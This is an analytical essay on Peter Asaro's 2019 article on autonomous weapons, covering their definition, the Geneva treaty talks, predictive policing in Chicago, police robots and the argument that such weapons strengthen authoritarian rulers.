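# Peter Asaro's "Algorithms of Violence": autonomous weapons, policing and political power

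## The article and the debate it entered

Peter Asaro's *Algorithms of Violence* (2019) is a journal article on the political and social effects of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has activated them. Asaro argues that these weapons threaten civil rights, people's ability to organise politically and democracy, as well as soldiers and civilians in war. He concludes that handing violence over to algorithms will best serve those most willing to use violence on a large scale.

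The article, whose subtitle is "Critical Social Perspectives on Autonomous Weapons", fills pages 537 to 555 of the summer 2019 issue of the quarterly *Social Research*. This was the first of two issues on algorithms that year under the journal's editor, Arien Mack. Mack wrote in the introduction to Social Research's *Algorithms* (2019) of bringing the subject "out of the realm of technology" and into social criticism. One article in the issue is more optimistic, reporting that an algorithm for bail decisions predicts which defendants will flee much better than judges do, because judges put too much weight on the current offence. Asaro is concerned instead with who commands the machine and what they can do with it.

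Asaro teaches at The New School in New York. According to *Peter Asaro*, a profile page from 4TU.Ethics and Technology, he has worked on robot vision and machine learning and helped design the language interface of the search engine Wolfram|Alpha. In September 2009, as he recounts in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow. The committee's mission statement already asked governments to discuss a prohibition. He has also been a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, so he writes about the treaty talks as an advocate.

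### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have never agreed on a definition, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs acknowledges in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Most working descriptions are close to the one above. Asaro made it more exact in 2012 by using the "kill chain", the US Air Force's name for the six steps of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. By his definition, a system is an autonomous weapon if it performs either the target step or the engage step without direct human control. Automating only the other steps does not make it one. The parts can also be in separate machines. A surveillance drone, a computer on another continent and a missile battery elsewhere make up an autonomous weapon system if no person intervenes between the drone's image and the missile's launch.

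None of this requires a machine with intentions. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program and press start, but they do not choose its moves, and the game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before.

A remotely piloted drone such as the Predator or the Reaper can take off, land and hold an orbit by itself, but it doesn't count as an autonomous weapon because a person picks the target and fires. Asaro said in an interview with the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, that campaigners spent years explaining this distinction (*Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro*, 2020). He said they asked people to picture the drone with software in place of the remote operator.

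A loitering munition is harder to classify. It carries a built-in warhead and circles over a chosen area until either an operator on the ground or its own sensors locate a target. The weapon is not autonomous if the operator locates the target and orders the strike, but it is if the sensors locate the target and the munition then dives. A person still picked the area and launched it, but did not know what it would hit. Heather Roff, a researcher who compiled a database of about 250 weapon systems, argued in a joint interview with Asaro, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that humans will always decide to send the weapon. She thought the useful questions were therefore what task they hand over, and how much time and distance separate their decision from the use of force. The definition covers both a munition that searches an empty stretch of sea for an hour and one that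 searches a city for a week, though these are very different weapons.

A bomb-disposal robot is not an autonomous weapon when an officer steers it and sets off the charge, because a person has chosen both the target and the moment. *CAT(0) geometry, robots, and society* (2019), by a mathematician who works on robot motion, describes how police in Dallas used a robot in July 2016 to kill the main suspect in the shooting of five officers. This was seemingly the first time US police had used a robot to kill a citizen. The case may trouble people for reasons that the definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover.

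The definition covers more than Asaro wants to ban. Landmines more or less meet it, and he calls them precursors. Some missile-defence systems arguably meet it too, but in the 2020 interview he said that campaigners were not really trying to ban those, because the systems do not aim at people. The definition can also cover too little. A badly trained person who watches a list of targets scroll past and presses a button for each is technically making decisions, but Asaro wrote in 2012 that such a person "may be no better than an automaton". The demand for "meaningful human control" responds to this problem by requiring that a person have the time, training and information to decide on each attack, and answer for it. By 2016 Asaro preferred to start from that requirement without settling the boundaries of "autonomy". States would have to show how people control each attack, whatever the technology.

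### The Geneva talks up to 2019

Asaro begins the 2019 article with diplomacy. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States add protocols on particular weapons to the treaty, and in 1995 they used one to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively. They decide by consensus, so a single objection could have kept autonomous weapons off the agenda, as the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, pointed out in *Report on Activities* (2014).

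The Human Rights Council discussed autonomous weapons before the CCW did. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Council, and several governments, among them Brazil, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for the CCW to take up the subject. That transfer mattered afterwards because the Council deals with what governments do to anyone, including their own citizens, whereas the CCW deals with the law of war.

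Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then a formal Group of Governmental Experts from 2017, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* ("LAWS" is the UN's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems). Asaro writes in his first paragraph that these meetings covered how existing law applies, where the technology is heading, and how modern militaries develop, evaluate and deploy highly automated systems. He adds that they also covered moral and ethical questions "to a lesser extent", including in a presentation he gave in 2014.

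*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists five agenda items from the 2019 talks: challenges to international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war), the characteristics of the weapons, the human element in the use of force, military applications, and policy options. Russia and the United States held that autonomy could improve compliance with the law, for example through greater precision, while Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought that it would undermine compliance. India wanted to treat the capacity to learn or to redefine a mission as a key characteristic of the weapons, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. Australia described how its forces keep people in charge from design to use. The American delegation preferred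 "human judgement" to "human control" and had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the final report.

Ethics came up mostly when Austria, Brazil and Mexico objected that the group was neglecting it. The chair's summary, United Nations (2019), approvingly describes the work as "throughout, rooted in IHL language and concepts". Asaro's account needs qualifying, since the 2015 meeting had also dealt with human rights and general security. But the eleven guiding principles that the CCW's members adopted in November 2019, some months after his article came out, support it. They cover accountability, legal reviews, hacking and the danger that terrorists might acquire the weapons, and none mentions police or a government that turns such weapons on its own population. The expert group was still at work in 2025.

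### Asaro's argument of 2012

Before 2019, Asaro was best known in this debate for a two-premise argument that has nothing to do with who holds power. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a later paper in the field, quotes the argument's conclusion as a model statement of the view it labels "Prohibitionism".

Asaro first argues that killing in war is lawful only after a human being has judged that particular killing justified. International humanitarian law requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians, to weigh harm to civilians against military gain, and to use force only when militarily necessary. Asaro argues that a programmer could not write these requirements down as sorting rules, and gives the example of civilians who lose protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the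 Red Cross, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do harm above a certain threshold, causes that harm in a single step, and aims to support one side against the other. Someone who shoots a soldier in self-defence against an unlawful attack may well meet the first two conditions but fails the third. An observer can tell the difference only by understanding what the person is doing and why. Asaro concludes that the law imposes "a duty on combatants to make a deliberate consideration" of the lives at stake, which no calculation can fulfil. He compares this to the courts, where due process includes the right to question whether a rule suits the case at all.

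The second premise is that a machine cannot make this judgement, and Asaro defends it with two arguments that he keeps separate. The first is empirical. He wrote in 2012 that law is not like chess and that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting readings of a case. That claim holds up poorly now that language models routinely compare rival interpretations of legal texts. The second argument is moral and does not depend on what computers can do. Asaro argues that military authority passes from one responsible person to another, and that whoever hands it down keeps a duty to supervise. A machine is not a responsible agent, so a commander could not pass authority to it even if it measurably outperformed people.

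Asaro concludes that nobody may delegate the decision to kill, and he asks for a treaty that makes this a norm for "each and every use of force". Such a treaty would be unusual because it would regulate how someone decides to use a weapon, while arms control normally regulates a type of weapon or its effects.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that autonomous weapons could avoid the wrongful killings that soldiers commit out of fear and exhaustion. He reasoned that a robot can sacrifice itself, and that a layer of software he called an "ethical governor" could block any action the law forbids. Asaro replies that soldiers could use that software themselves. If a program recognises civilians better than people do, it could advise the soldier or lock the trigger, while a person still makes the decision to fire. This is a good answer when there is time to consult someone, but it is weaker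 when an attack comes too fast or the enemy has jammed the radio link, which are among the situations in which armies most want autonomy.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars, objected that a ban would be unworkable because the technology was coming anyway, in small steps. They added that the moral principle behind it is one that a person "either accepts or does not". Asaro replied to the first point that inventing a technology does not determine whether it is adopted. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions, he argued, have not eliminated either weapon, but have made both harder to produce at a profit and to use without repercussions. He replied to the second point that the principle does not rest on intuition alone, since the law of war already presupposes human agents. The law does presuppose them, but the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions had no other kind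 of combatant to think about. Their assumption shows that the law must always require human agents only if one already accepts the moral principle, and a reader who cares only about the number of dead will not accept it.

### From the single killing to the balance of power

Asaro's 2012 argument applies equally to every owner of an autonomous weapon. A democracy defending itself and a dictator clearing a public square would commit the same wrong each time they let a machine decide to kill. In 2019, Asaro also asked who becomes stronger when such weapons exist.

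Asaro's 2012 paper mentions policing, crowd control, border control and the guarding of prisoners, but sets them aside because the funding and interest were military. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, counted Asaro among the writers who thought mainly about war, and also considered what authoritarian regimes might do with the weapons at home. Asaro first puts domestic use in the foreground in the 2019 article. He published a paper on predictive policing in the same year.

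The new question changes which objections count. Arkin's case would be strongest for a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a combatant, and Asaro's only reply from the 2012 paper would be the moral premise. On the 2019 question, that accuracy might make matters worse, because an accurate, obedient weapon is more useful than a clumsy one to a ruler with a list of opponents. Asaro made a similar point about war in the Carnegie Council interview. He said that when American forces switched to precision-guided bombs, the cost of hitting a target fell about tenfold and the lists of targets grew tenfold, but he gave no source for the figures. If they are roughly right, a bomb that kills a fifth as many bystanders per strike would still kill twice as many over a campaign.

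In the abstract of the 2019 article, Asaro writes that debate has so far concentrated on military matters and international stability. He argues that autonomous weapons also present "dire threats" to human and civil rights, to the public's ability to organise, and to democracy. They could further empower tyrants, erode democracies, and produce more social, economic and political inequality than human police and soldiers have ever made possible. The abstract ends with the general claim about algorithms and those most willing to deploy violence at scale.

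Asaro first says that the weapons *could* empower tyrants, then that automation *will* best serve the most violent. The second claim is much stronger, though it allows that restrained governments would also gain something, as long as unrestrained ones gain more. Both claims are forecasts, unlike his 2012 argument. If autonomous weapons did little for dictators, the political argument would fail, but the moral case against delegating killing would be unaffected. Asaro has not softened the forecast since. In *Una máquina no debería poder decidir si una persona vive o muere* (2024), an interview with the Spanish magazine La Marea, he predicted that the weapons would spread to police and border forces and that authoritarian governments would use them on their own populations.

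The two arguments also lead to somewhat different remedies. A rule that a person must decide on each attack fully meets the 2012 objection. It also helps with the 2019 objection, since every use of force would then need at least one willing person. But a government with a few hundred loyal operators could fully comply with the rule and still do without most of its army.

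## Structural violence, algorithmic violence and automated policing

Asaro's 2019 question of who becomes stronger applies equally to systems that don't fire weapons, such as software that stops welfare payments or ranks people for police attention. Some writers call such software violent too. Whether they are right depends on how broadly one defines violence, and Asaro's own argument requires only a narrow definition.

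### Three concepts of violence

The peace researcher Johan Galtung gives the widest concept of violence in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969). He defines violence as whatever keeps people's physical and mental lives below the level they could have reached with the knowledge and resources of their time. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably not violence, because nobody knew how to prevent it, but a death from it today is, because doctors can cure the disease.

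Galtung calls violence personal when somebody commits it and structural when nobody does. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. Structural violence shows up as unequal power and consequently as unequal chances in life, as when the upper classes live twice as long as the lower. The definition doesn't depend on intent. Galtung thought that an ethics aimed only at intended harm would catch small offenders and miss large ones, though he also warned against attending only to structures. He sometimes called structural violence "social injustice" to avoid overusing the word "violence".

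In *On Algorithmic Violence* (2017), the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha proposed the concept of algorithmic violence, defined as the violence an automated decision system inflicts "by preventing people from meeting their basic needs". This is narrower than Galtung's concept, which does not require an automated system and would count any avoidable shortfall, not only an unmet basic need.

Automating physical force is narrower still and means giving a machine the decision to injure or restrain someone, the act itself, or both. An autonomous weapon makes the decision and carries it out, while a remotely controlled robot performs the act but leaves the decision to its operator.

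The three concepts apply differently to a program that wrongly stops someone's benefits, a police list of people at risk of violence, and a robot that decides by itself to shoot.

| | Structural violence | Algorithmic violence | Automation of physical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits program | Yes, if the loss was avoidable and no one person inflicted it | Yes, since the claimant needs the money for food and rent | No |
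| Police risk list | Yes, if it worsens the life chances of people who already have less power | Only if the police attention costs people something basic, such as a job or a home | No, because officers still decide and act |
| Armed robot | Unclear | Only by stretching the definition | Yes |

The robot is hard to classify in Galtung's terms because he sorts violence by whether a person committed it. The killing looks personal because officials sent the robot out, but none of them chose the victim. A robot that never fires is easier to classify. Galtung held that displaying weapons may already be a kind of psychological violence because it constrains what people dare to do, so an armed robot parked beside a demonstration could count as violent before it had hurt anyone.

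Asaro is concerned with physical force, which he does not want delegated to machines. His abstract in Social Research refers to "the automation of violence through algorithms" and does not mention structural violence, so calling the article a study of structural violence is an interpretation. It has some basis, since Galtung would call the inequality that Asaro predicts structural violence. But the abstract presents inequality as a result of the weapons, not as the violence being automated.

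The "critical" perspectives in the subtitle belong to a tradition that asks whom a technology serves and whom it exposes to force, as well as whether it works. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and machines interact, gives an example in *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (2021), a written discussion among six researchers by Bellanova, Irion and colleagues. She describes a 2010 newspaper photograph of a control console for armed robots, with a caption explaining that such robots were "helping to keep humans away from danger". The caption refers only to the operators and leaves out the people the robots might shoot. Suchman's observation shows whose safety the newspaper considered, but it doesn't show that the robots do more harm than good, since protecting soldiers is a real benefit.

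### Is every injustice violence?

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, in *Violence* (1998), objects that wide concepts such as structural violence cover too much and build a moral verdict into the word, when the disturbing question is whether violence is sometimes permissible. That question matters for the police, whom the state authorises to use force. In a 2008 book quoted in the chapter *What is Violence?*, Coady adds that unfair wages and unequal schools may need quite different remedies from assault and murder, and that calling them all violence encourages the belief that one set of techniques will work for everything.

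Galtung, by contrast, feared that if violence meant only deliberate physical injury, a society could abolish it and remain intolerable. *Structural Violence*, written in reply to Coady, argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of the criticisms. Narrow definitions also have problems. *What is Violence?* borrows an example from the philosopher John Harris, in which rebels poison a water supply or lock residents in their homes to starve. Neither act is forceful, but people concerned with violence as a political problem should plainly want to stop both. The same chapter cites the philosopher Robert Audi, who ties violence to vigorous action and concludes that murder by gassing is not properly called violence. By that standard, a robot that killed with gas would not be violent, which is an odd result for a debate about weapons.

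Kristina Irion, a legal scholar, raises a version of Coady's objection in the discussion by Bellanova and colleagues. She asks what a non-violent alternative would look like, and what would be left of the criticism, if nearly all collection and processing of data is violent. She suggests reserving the word "violence" for algorithms that "mean and do harm" and finding other names for unfairness and exploitation. Her co-author Rune Saugmann replies that the concept is useful precisely because it covers practices that are not violent in the traditional sense. His example is YouTube, whose owner did not intend to spread extremism but, in his view, helped build the infrastructure for it. The six co-authors do not resolve the disagreement.

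Coady's point that different harms need different remedies is hard to answer in the case of autonomous weapons. A claimant whose benefits stop needs a caseworker and a right of appeal, not a weapons treaty, and neither of those remedies would help a crowd facing armed drones. Asaro loses little by accepting the objection, because a machine that shoots people is violent on almost any definition. Galtung's concept of structural violence is more useful for explaining why some groups end up on police lists more often than others.

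The political theorist Davide Panagia told the philosopher Brad Evans, in *Histories of Violence: The Violence of the Algorithm*, that algorithms intensify and scale up existing ways of governing, and the violence that comes with them, but do not bring new forms of violence as such. One of his examples is a program for predicting theft, whose designers adapted an equation for earthquake aftershocks, reasoning that one burglary may set off others nearby. The program works without an account of why people steal, and Panagia worries that police can treat anything that moves as something to track.

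This is less of a disagreement with Asaro than it first appears. Asaro's forecast about inequality is also a claim about scale. A bullet injures a body in the same way whoever fires it. The command structure may be new, because a machine has no conscience to appeal to. That matters most for the question of authoritarian rulers.

### Chicago's list and Chicago's summer jobs

A risk list harms people only when someone acts on it. In the United States, a police officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop a person in the street, and judges assess it by considering all the circumstances together. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh noted that the Supreme Court has refused to quantify this standard. This flexibility lets officers draw on many kinds of data. A high score on a list could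 therefore help justify a stop, and a stop can end in the use of force.

Asaro's other 2019 paper, on how designers should build predictive policing systems, contrasts two approaches. In what he calls "models of threat", designers assume that the world divides into threats and non-threats, and that their main task is to sort people more accurately with more data. They do not consider themselves responsible for what the police do with the results. Under an "ethics of care", designers try to benefit everyone whom the data describe, as well as the system's users. They ask what leads people into crime and how a new tool will affect relations between the police and a neighbourhood. They still use data, but do not expect better data to solve a social problem.

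His example is Chicago, which had 758 homicides in 2016. From 2012 the police there used a Strategic Subjects List, which officers called the "heat list". A researcher at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the algorithm. It gave each person a score of up to 500, based on some 48 factors, including arrests, gang affiliation and having been the victim of a crime, and on the people they had been arrested with. One version covered more than 398,000 people and marked 1,400 as high-risk. Of the 258 with the top score, only 48% had ever been arrested for a gun crime.

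The score combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot. Many officers did not know this and assumed everyone on the list was a perpetrator. Some visited high-scoring people at home to tell them that the police were watching. More commonly, officers consulted the list after a shooting to find people to question. Asaro explains that a police department might not mind the confusion, because its managers judge it by the number of violent crimes, and a likely victim could raise that number as much as a likely gunman could. But it matters a great deal to the person concerned whether the police come to protect or to arrest them.

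Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the 2013 pilot, when the list had 426 names. They matched these people statistically with similar people who were not on it. Listed people were neither more nor less likely than the matched group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find leads for closing cases. In a separate analysis, they found no detectable change in the citywide homicide trend. Matching cannot rule out every hidden difference between the groups, and commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, so the study is better evidence of how police used this list than of how accurate prediction is in general.

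Asaro contrasts the list with One Summer Plus, a city programme that gave more than 700 young people minimum-wage jobs in 2012, for 25 hours a week over eight weeks. They came from 13 schools in poor, violent neighbourhoods. In the year before, applicants had missed six weeks of school on average, and about a fifth had been arrested. The economist Sara Heller studied the programme in a randomised trial of 1,634 applicants. Over 16 months, those offered a job had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime, or about four fewer per hundred young people. Most of the drop came after the jobs had ended, which counts against the explanation that the work simply kept them busy. Asaro gives an earlier figure of 51% in his main text and the 43% in a note.

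The jobs result is better established than the RAND result, because only Heller could randomise. But the example is a weak comparison between two ways of using data, because the jobs programme hardly used prediction. The city chose schools, and Asaro himself says it had no sophisticated method for identifying individuals. The two groups also differed, since the programme's participants were students who had applied for a job, while the heat list named people the police thought most likely to be involved in a shooting.

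A fairer test would offer help to people whom an algorithm had ranked as high-risk. Heller and other economists later came closer with READI Chicago, which offered 18 months of paid work and behavioural therapy to men at very high risk, some of whom an algorithm had selected. Among 2,456 men, they found no statistically clear effect on their main measure, an index of serious violence, although arrests for shootings and homicides fell. A caring purpose evidently does not guarantee results either. Asaro's more modest claim, that a prediction's value depends on how people use it, is easier to defend.

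Some American cities have since given up predictive systems. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles ended a decade-long experiment with the crime-forecasting program PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned the technology that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. Even so, more police departments than ever were using data-driven methods.

In April 2025 the civil-liberties group Statewatch published official documents about a British Ministry of Justice project to predict who would commit murder. Statewatch said the data included people without convictions, among them victims of domestic abuse. The ministry denied this, saying the project was only for research and used data only on people with at least one conviction. If Statewatch is right, the designers mixed victims with suspects, as Chicago's had. Either way, the documents concern a forecasting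 tool, and no officer is known to have used force because of it.

### Robots that use force

Three years before his article on autonomous weapons, Asaro (2016) wrote about physical force in policing in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, addressing people who design interactions between humans and robots. The state allows police officers to use violent and even lethal force in some circumstances, above all against an immediate threat. A designer of an armed police robot has to decide how the robot should apply that rule, or whether to exclude such force. Asaro calls this the "deadly design problem".

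Asaro grants that a robot might recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but the rest of the legal guidelines are harder to implement. Whether a threat is immediate depends on a person's intentions and abilities, and on who else is nearby. A man who reaches into his jacket may be going for a gun or for his identity papers. Better computer vision helps identify the object, but the decision often has to be made before the object is visible. An officer can claim self-defence, but a robot has no life to lose, so only danger to somebody else could justify its shooting a person. Asaro asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people, and to consider ethical codes and laws against such robots.

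The known American cases are simpler. In Dallas in 2016, an officer controlled the robot throughout. A legal commentator for the Future of Life Institute compared setting off its bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger, and said the lines of liability were the same. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, agreed that the constitutional rules on police force generally do not depend on the weapon used. It accepted that killing by remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations, but urged communities to consider the questions such force raises.

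In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with remotely controlled robots when lives were at imminent risk and other options had failed or would not be enough. The board reversed the decision a week later, after protests. In a report for NPR by Shapiro and Scott (2022), Paul Scharre, who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out that police robots were not autonomous. He added that soldiers use robots in combat to kill an enemy, whereas police exist to protect citizens and should kill only as a last resort.

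Both cases show that police and politicians will consider killing at a distance, but they are not evidence that police are about to let machines choose targets. The distinction between the two may become less clear, however. The legal survey *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) found that police robots already differ in how much they can do without human intervention, and it lists the use of force among their functions.

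There is a serious case for police robots. The law review article *Policing Police Robots* suggests that they could keep officers out of volatile situations, and that suspects might suffer fewer injuries if robots assisted with arrests and searches. A contributor to Duck of Minerva explains that an officer at the scene may shoot for fear of being shot, while a remote operator has no such fear and can wait. If a large share of police shootings happen because officers are afraid, robots could save many lives, most of them suspects'.

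The same contributor replies that a robot that can deliver a bomb can usually also deliver tear gas or a stun grenade. Once no officer is in danger, police can try those first, and any continued use of lethal force needs explaining. Dallas was an unusually hard case because the gunman had already killed five officers. In an ordinary stand-off, the safety that robots give police is also a reason to arm the robots with non-lethal weapons. But police may also use force more often as it becomes safer for them, much as Asaro says the American target lists grew when bombing became cheaper. Two American episodes cannot show which effect would be larger.

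The case for police robots also depends on keeping officers away from danger, which remote control already does. Making the robots autonomous would make officers no safer, except where the radio link fails or one officer has to run many robots at once. A police chief short of staff might well want one officer to run many robots, but an officer supervising twenty would have little time to decide whether a man reaching into his jacket is a threat.

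## Whether autonomous weapons would strengthen tyrants and weaken democracies

Asaro's political argument depends on people's ability to refuse orders. If one officer running twenty robots replaces twenty officers, nineteen fewer people could refuse. A ruler who fears an uprising therefore has a stronger reason to want this arrangement than a short-staffed police chief does.

### The argument in steps

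In his abstract for Social Research, Asaro compares autonomous weapons with "human police and military forces", which suggests that human forces have so far limited what rulers could do. He does not explain this limit in the abstract, but he did in a Carnegie Council interview the following year. His argument, with the missing steps filled in, is as follows.

1. Repressing a large population takes the cooperation of many people. (Supplied here; Asaro seems to take it for granted.)
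2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes enough of them do to bring down a ruler. (From the interview.)
3. Autonomous weapons do not refuse, and a few people can command many of them. (From the interview.)
4. The weapons therefore remove a check on rulers, which empowers tyrants and erodes democracies. (The result is in the abstract, but the inference is supplied.)
5. The rulers who gain most are those most willing to use violence on a large scale. (From the abstract.)

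The fifth step follows from the fourth with one added premise. Soldiers who would always obey an order to fire on a crowd benefit only a ruler who would give that order.

Heather Roff, who compiled the weapons database, had already made the argument in terms of how leaders reward their supporters, in a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva. She drew on a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader survives by keeping a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to hold power. The leader rewards this group with money, status or policies it likes. The people who carry out repression also expect rewards, and may turn on a leader who disappoints them. Roff suggested that a leader could stop rewarding these enforcers if autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track faces, movements and social media, carried out the repression instead. The leader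 could then use fear to control even the coalition.

Roff considered the objection that no ruler governs without large institutions, whose staff want something in return. She accepted that this had always been true, but replied that no ruler had ever had such weapons. Her reply leaves open the possibility that a ruler could govern without those institutions, but doesn't make it likely. A reader who commented on the post made the more modest argument that the ruler would still depend on people, but on far fewer of them. Riot-control robots might still need remote operators, but these could be few and work in a handful of buildings, where some armed loyalists could guard them and digital records would show what each operator had done.

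Suppose, as an invented example, that a ruler has 200,000 police and soldiers. Of these, 2,000 would fire on an unarmed crowd without hesitation, and one in five of the rest would refuse. A crackdown that needs 10,000 people would take all 2,000 and another 8,000 from the rest. About 1,600 people would then refuse, in front of colleagues who may still be undecided. If autonomous weapons reduce the number needed to 50 operators, the ruler can choose them all from the 2,000, and nobody refuses. The ruler can also pay each person more, since a $100 million fund provides $10,000 each for 10,000 people but $2 million each for 50.

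Having so few operators also endangers the ruler. Each commands 2% of the force, so ten conspirators would control a fifth of it. With human police, that would take 2,000 officers. The example also leaves out the people who repair and program the machines. If there are 3,000 of them, the ruler again depends on thousands of people, although a mechanic who services a drone does not have to face the crowd it attacks. These numbers depend on autonomy, which would let 50 people run thousands of drones. If they could only fly one each by remote control, they could not hold a city.

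### Evidence on refusal and on surveillance

Asaro supports his claim that refusals matter with a single case. He says the Egyptian army refused an order to attack the demonstrators in Cairo's Tahrir Square during the Arab Spring, and the regime fell. Egypt's military leaders later gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone had told them to fire. The restraint did not last, and in August 2013 Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of people while clearing a sit-in at another Cairo square, Rabaa al-Adawiya. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused to lead his troops against demonstrators, but the government replaced him, and his army took part in the crackdown under other commanders.

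A better test would compare many uprisings. Political scientists already collect data on "maximalist campaigns", mass movements that try to oust a regime or win independence, as one of them explains in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*. But even a strong correlation between defections and success would be hard to interpret, because soldiers have good reason to change sides once a regime is about to fall anyway. Refusals plausibly matter, since rulers would hardly spend so much on keeping their guards loyal if they could take obedience for granted, but we can't tell how much they matter from Tahrir Square.

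The evidence on surveillance is better. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition and political unrest in China. They used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

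Whether the technology then reduced unrest was harder to measure, because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look ineffective. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which police cannot control. Weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had built up more facial-recognition capacity by the previous quarter. AI bought by other branches of government made no such difference, so general wealth or enthusiasm for technology probably does not explain the result.

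The study also supports part of the third step. Police agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Within two years of a first contract with police in a restive area, a firm was producing about 49% more software products, and such contracts tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin exporting. A government that buys the technology to control its own population may therefore help supply it to other governments.

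Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data on unrest come from news reports, which could miss protests that censors kept out of the news. More importantly for Asaro's argument, facial recognition only finds people, so the state still depends on officers who can refuse to detain them.

The result might mean that armed autonomy matters less than Asaro thinks. A government that identifies organisers early and visits them at home may never need to order anyone to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would add most where surveillance had failed to stop a crowd from gathering, but there is no comparable evidence from such a case. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, names Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine as places where forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous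 mode, though he notes that it is unclear whether anyone has used that mode in Ukraine. All four are wars between armed forces, so they are little evidence of how such weapons would work against demonstrators.

### Political organising and inequality

Asaro lists the public's ability to organise as a separate thing that autonomous weapons threaten. A crowd protects its members because the police cannot easily pick out one person among thousands, and because they may hesitate to hurt so many people in public. Facial recognition makes individuals easier to pick out, and the Chinese study gives some idea of the effect. Autonomous weapons would make human hesitation less of a protection. Human Rights Watch argues that using them would be incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly, which it considers essential to democracy.

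Autonomous weapons could pose this threat without killing anyone. The reader who commented on Roff's post thought robots could make protests easier to suppress without giving protesters powerful symbols. Images of dead demonstrators sometimes bring more people into the streets. If a ruler's machines dispersed every march with tear gas, they might kill nobody and still leave the opposition unable to meet.

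The claim about inequality has less support. Roff's argument supplies one mechanism, since a ruler who no longer has to reward thousands of officers can keep more for a small circle. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* adds another, arguing that if AI replaces human labour, wealth will become more concentrated and civil society less able to resist. Workers would lose the power to strike at about the same time that autonomous weapons replaced soldiers who could refuse orders.

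In a TED talk, the novelist Daniel Suarez argues that gunpowder made castles obsolete and large armies decisive, so rulers came to rely on more of their people and began to share power with them. He fears that robotic weapons, which need very few people, could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy". But Napoleon and Stalin both raised enormous armies without giving their soldiers much say in government, so the need for mass armies was at most one of several pressures on rulers to share power.

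The political scientist Erik Gartzke applies similar reasoning to foreign rule in *Democracy and Robots* (2020). He suggests that a second colonial era may emerge, since automation could lower the cost of occupying a country as well as the risks of battle. Asaro, however, told the Carnegie Council that much of the military advantage would go to smaller states, because cheap swarms could threaten an aircraft carrier that is very expensive to replace. If both are right, a weak state could become harder to defeat in battle while its people became easier to rule, whether by a foreign power or their own government.

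### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never acts out of anger. He writes that decades of psychological research show how far bias, fear and exhaustion distort decisions in combat. He also doubts that soldiers' ability to refuse illegal orders is much of a safeguard. He thinks they are far more likely to obey such orders, given how many civilians are deliberately killed in armed conflict each year, and cites a list of 20 conflict locations, each with more than 1,000 such deaths a year.

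We can't tell from that list how often soldiers refuse, because refused orders often leave no record, unlike massacres. Heller may well be right, but Asaro's argument could still hold. In the invented example, there are 1,600 refusals even though four out of five ordinary officers obey. Those refusals would have to come close together, since a ruler can replace a few scattered individuals, as the Chinese government did in 1989. Heller is also writing about war, and soldiers may be less willing to shoot people from their own towns than to shoot foreigners, although a ruler can often send troops from another region.

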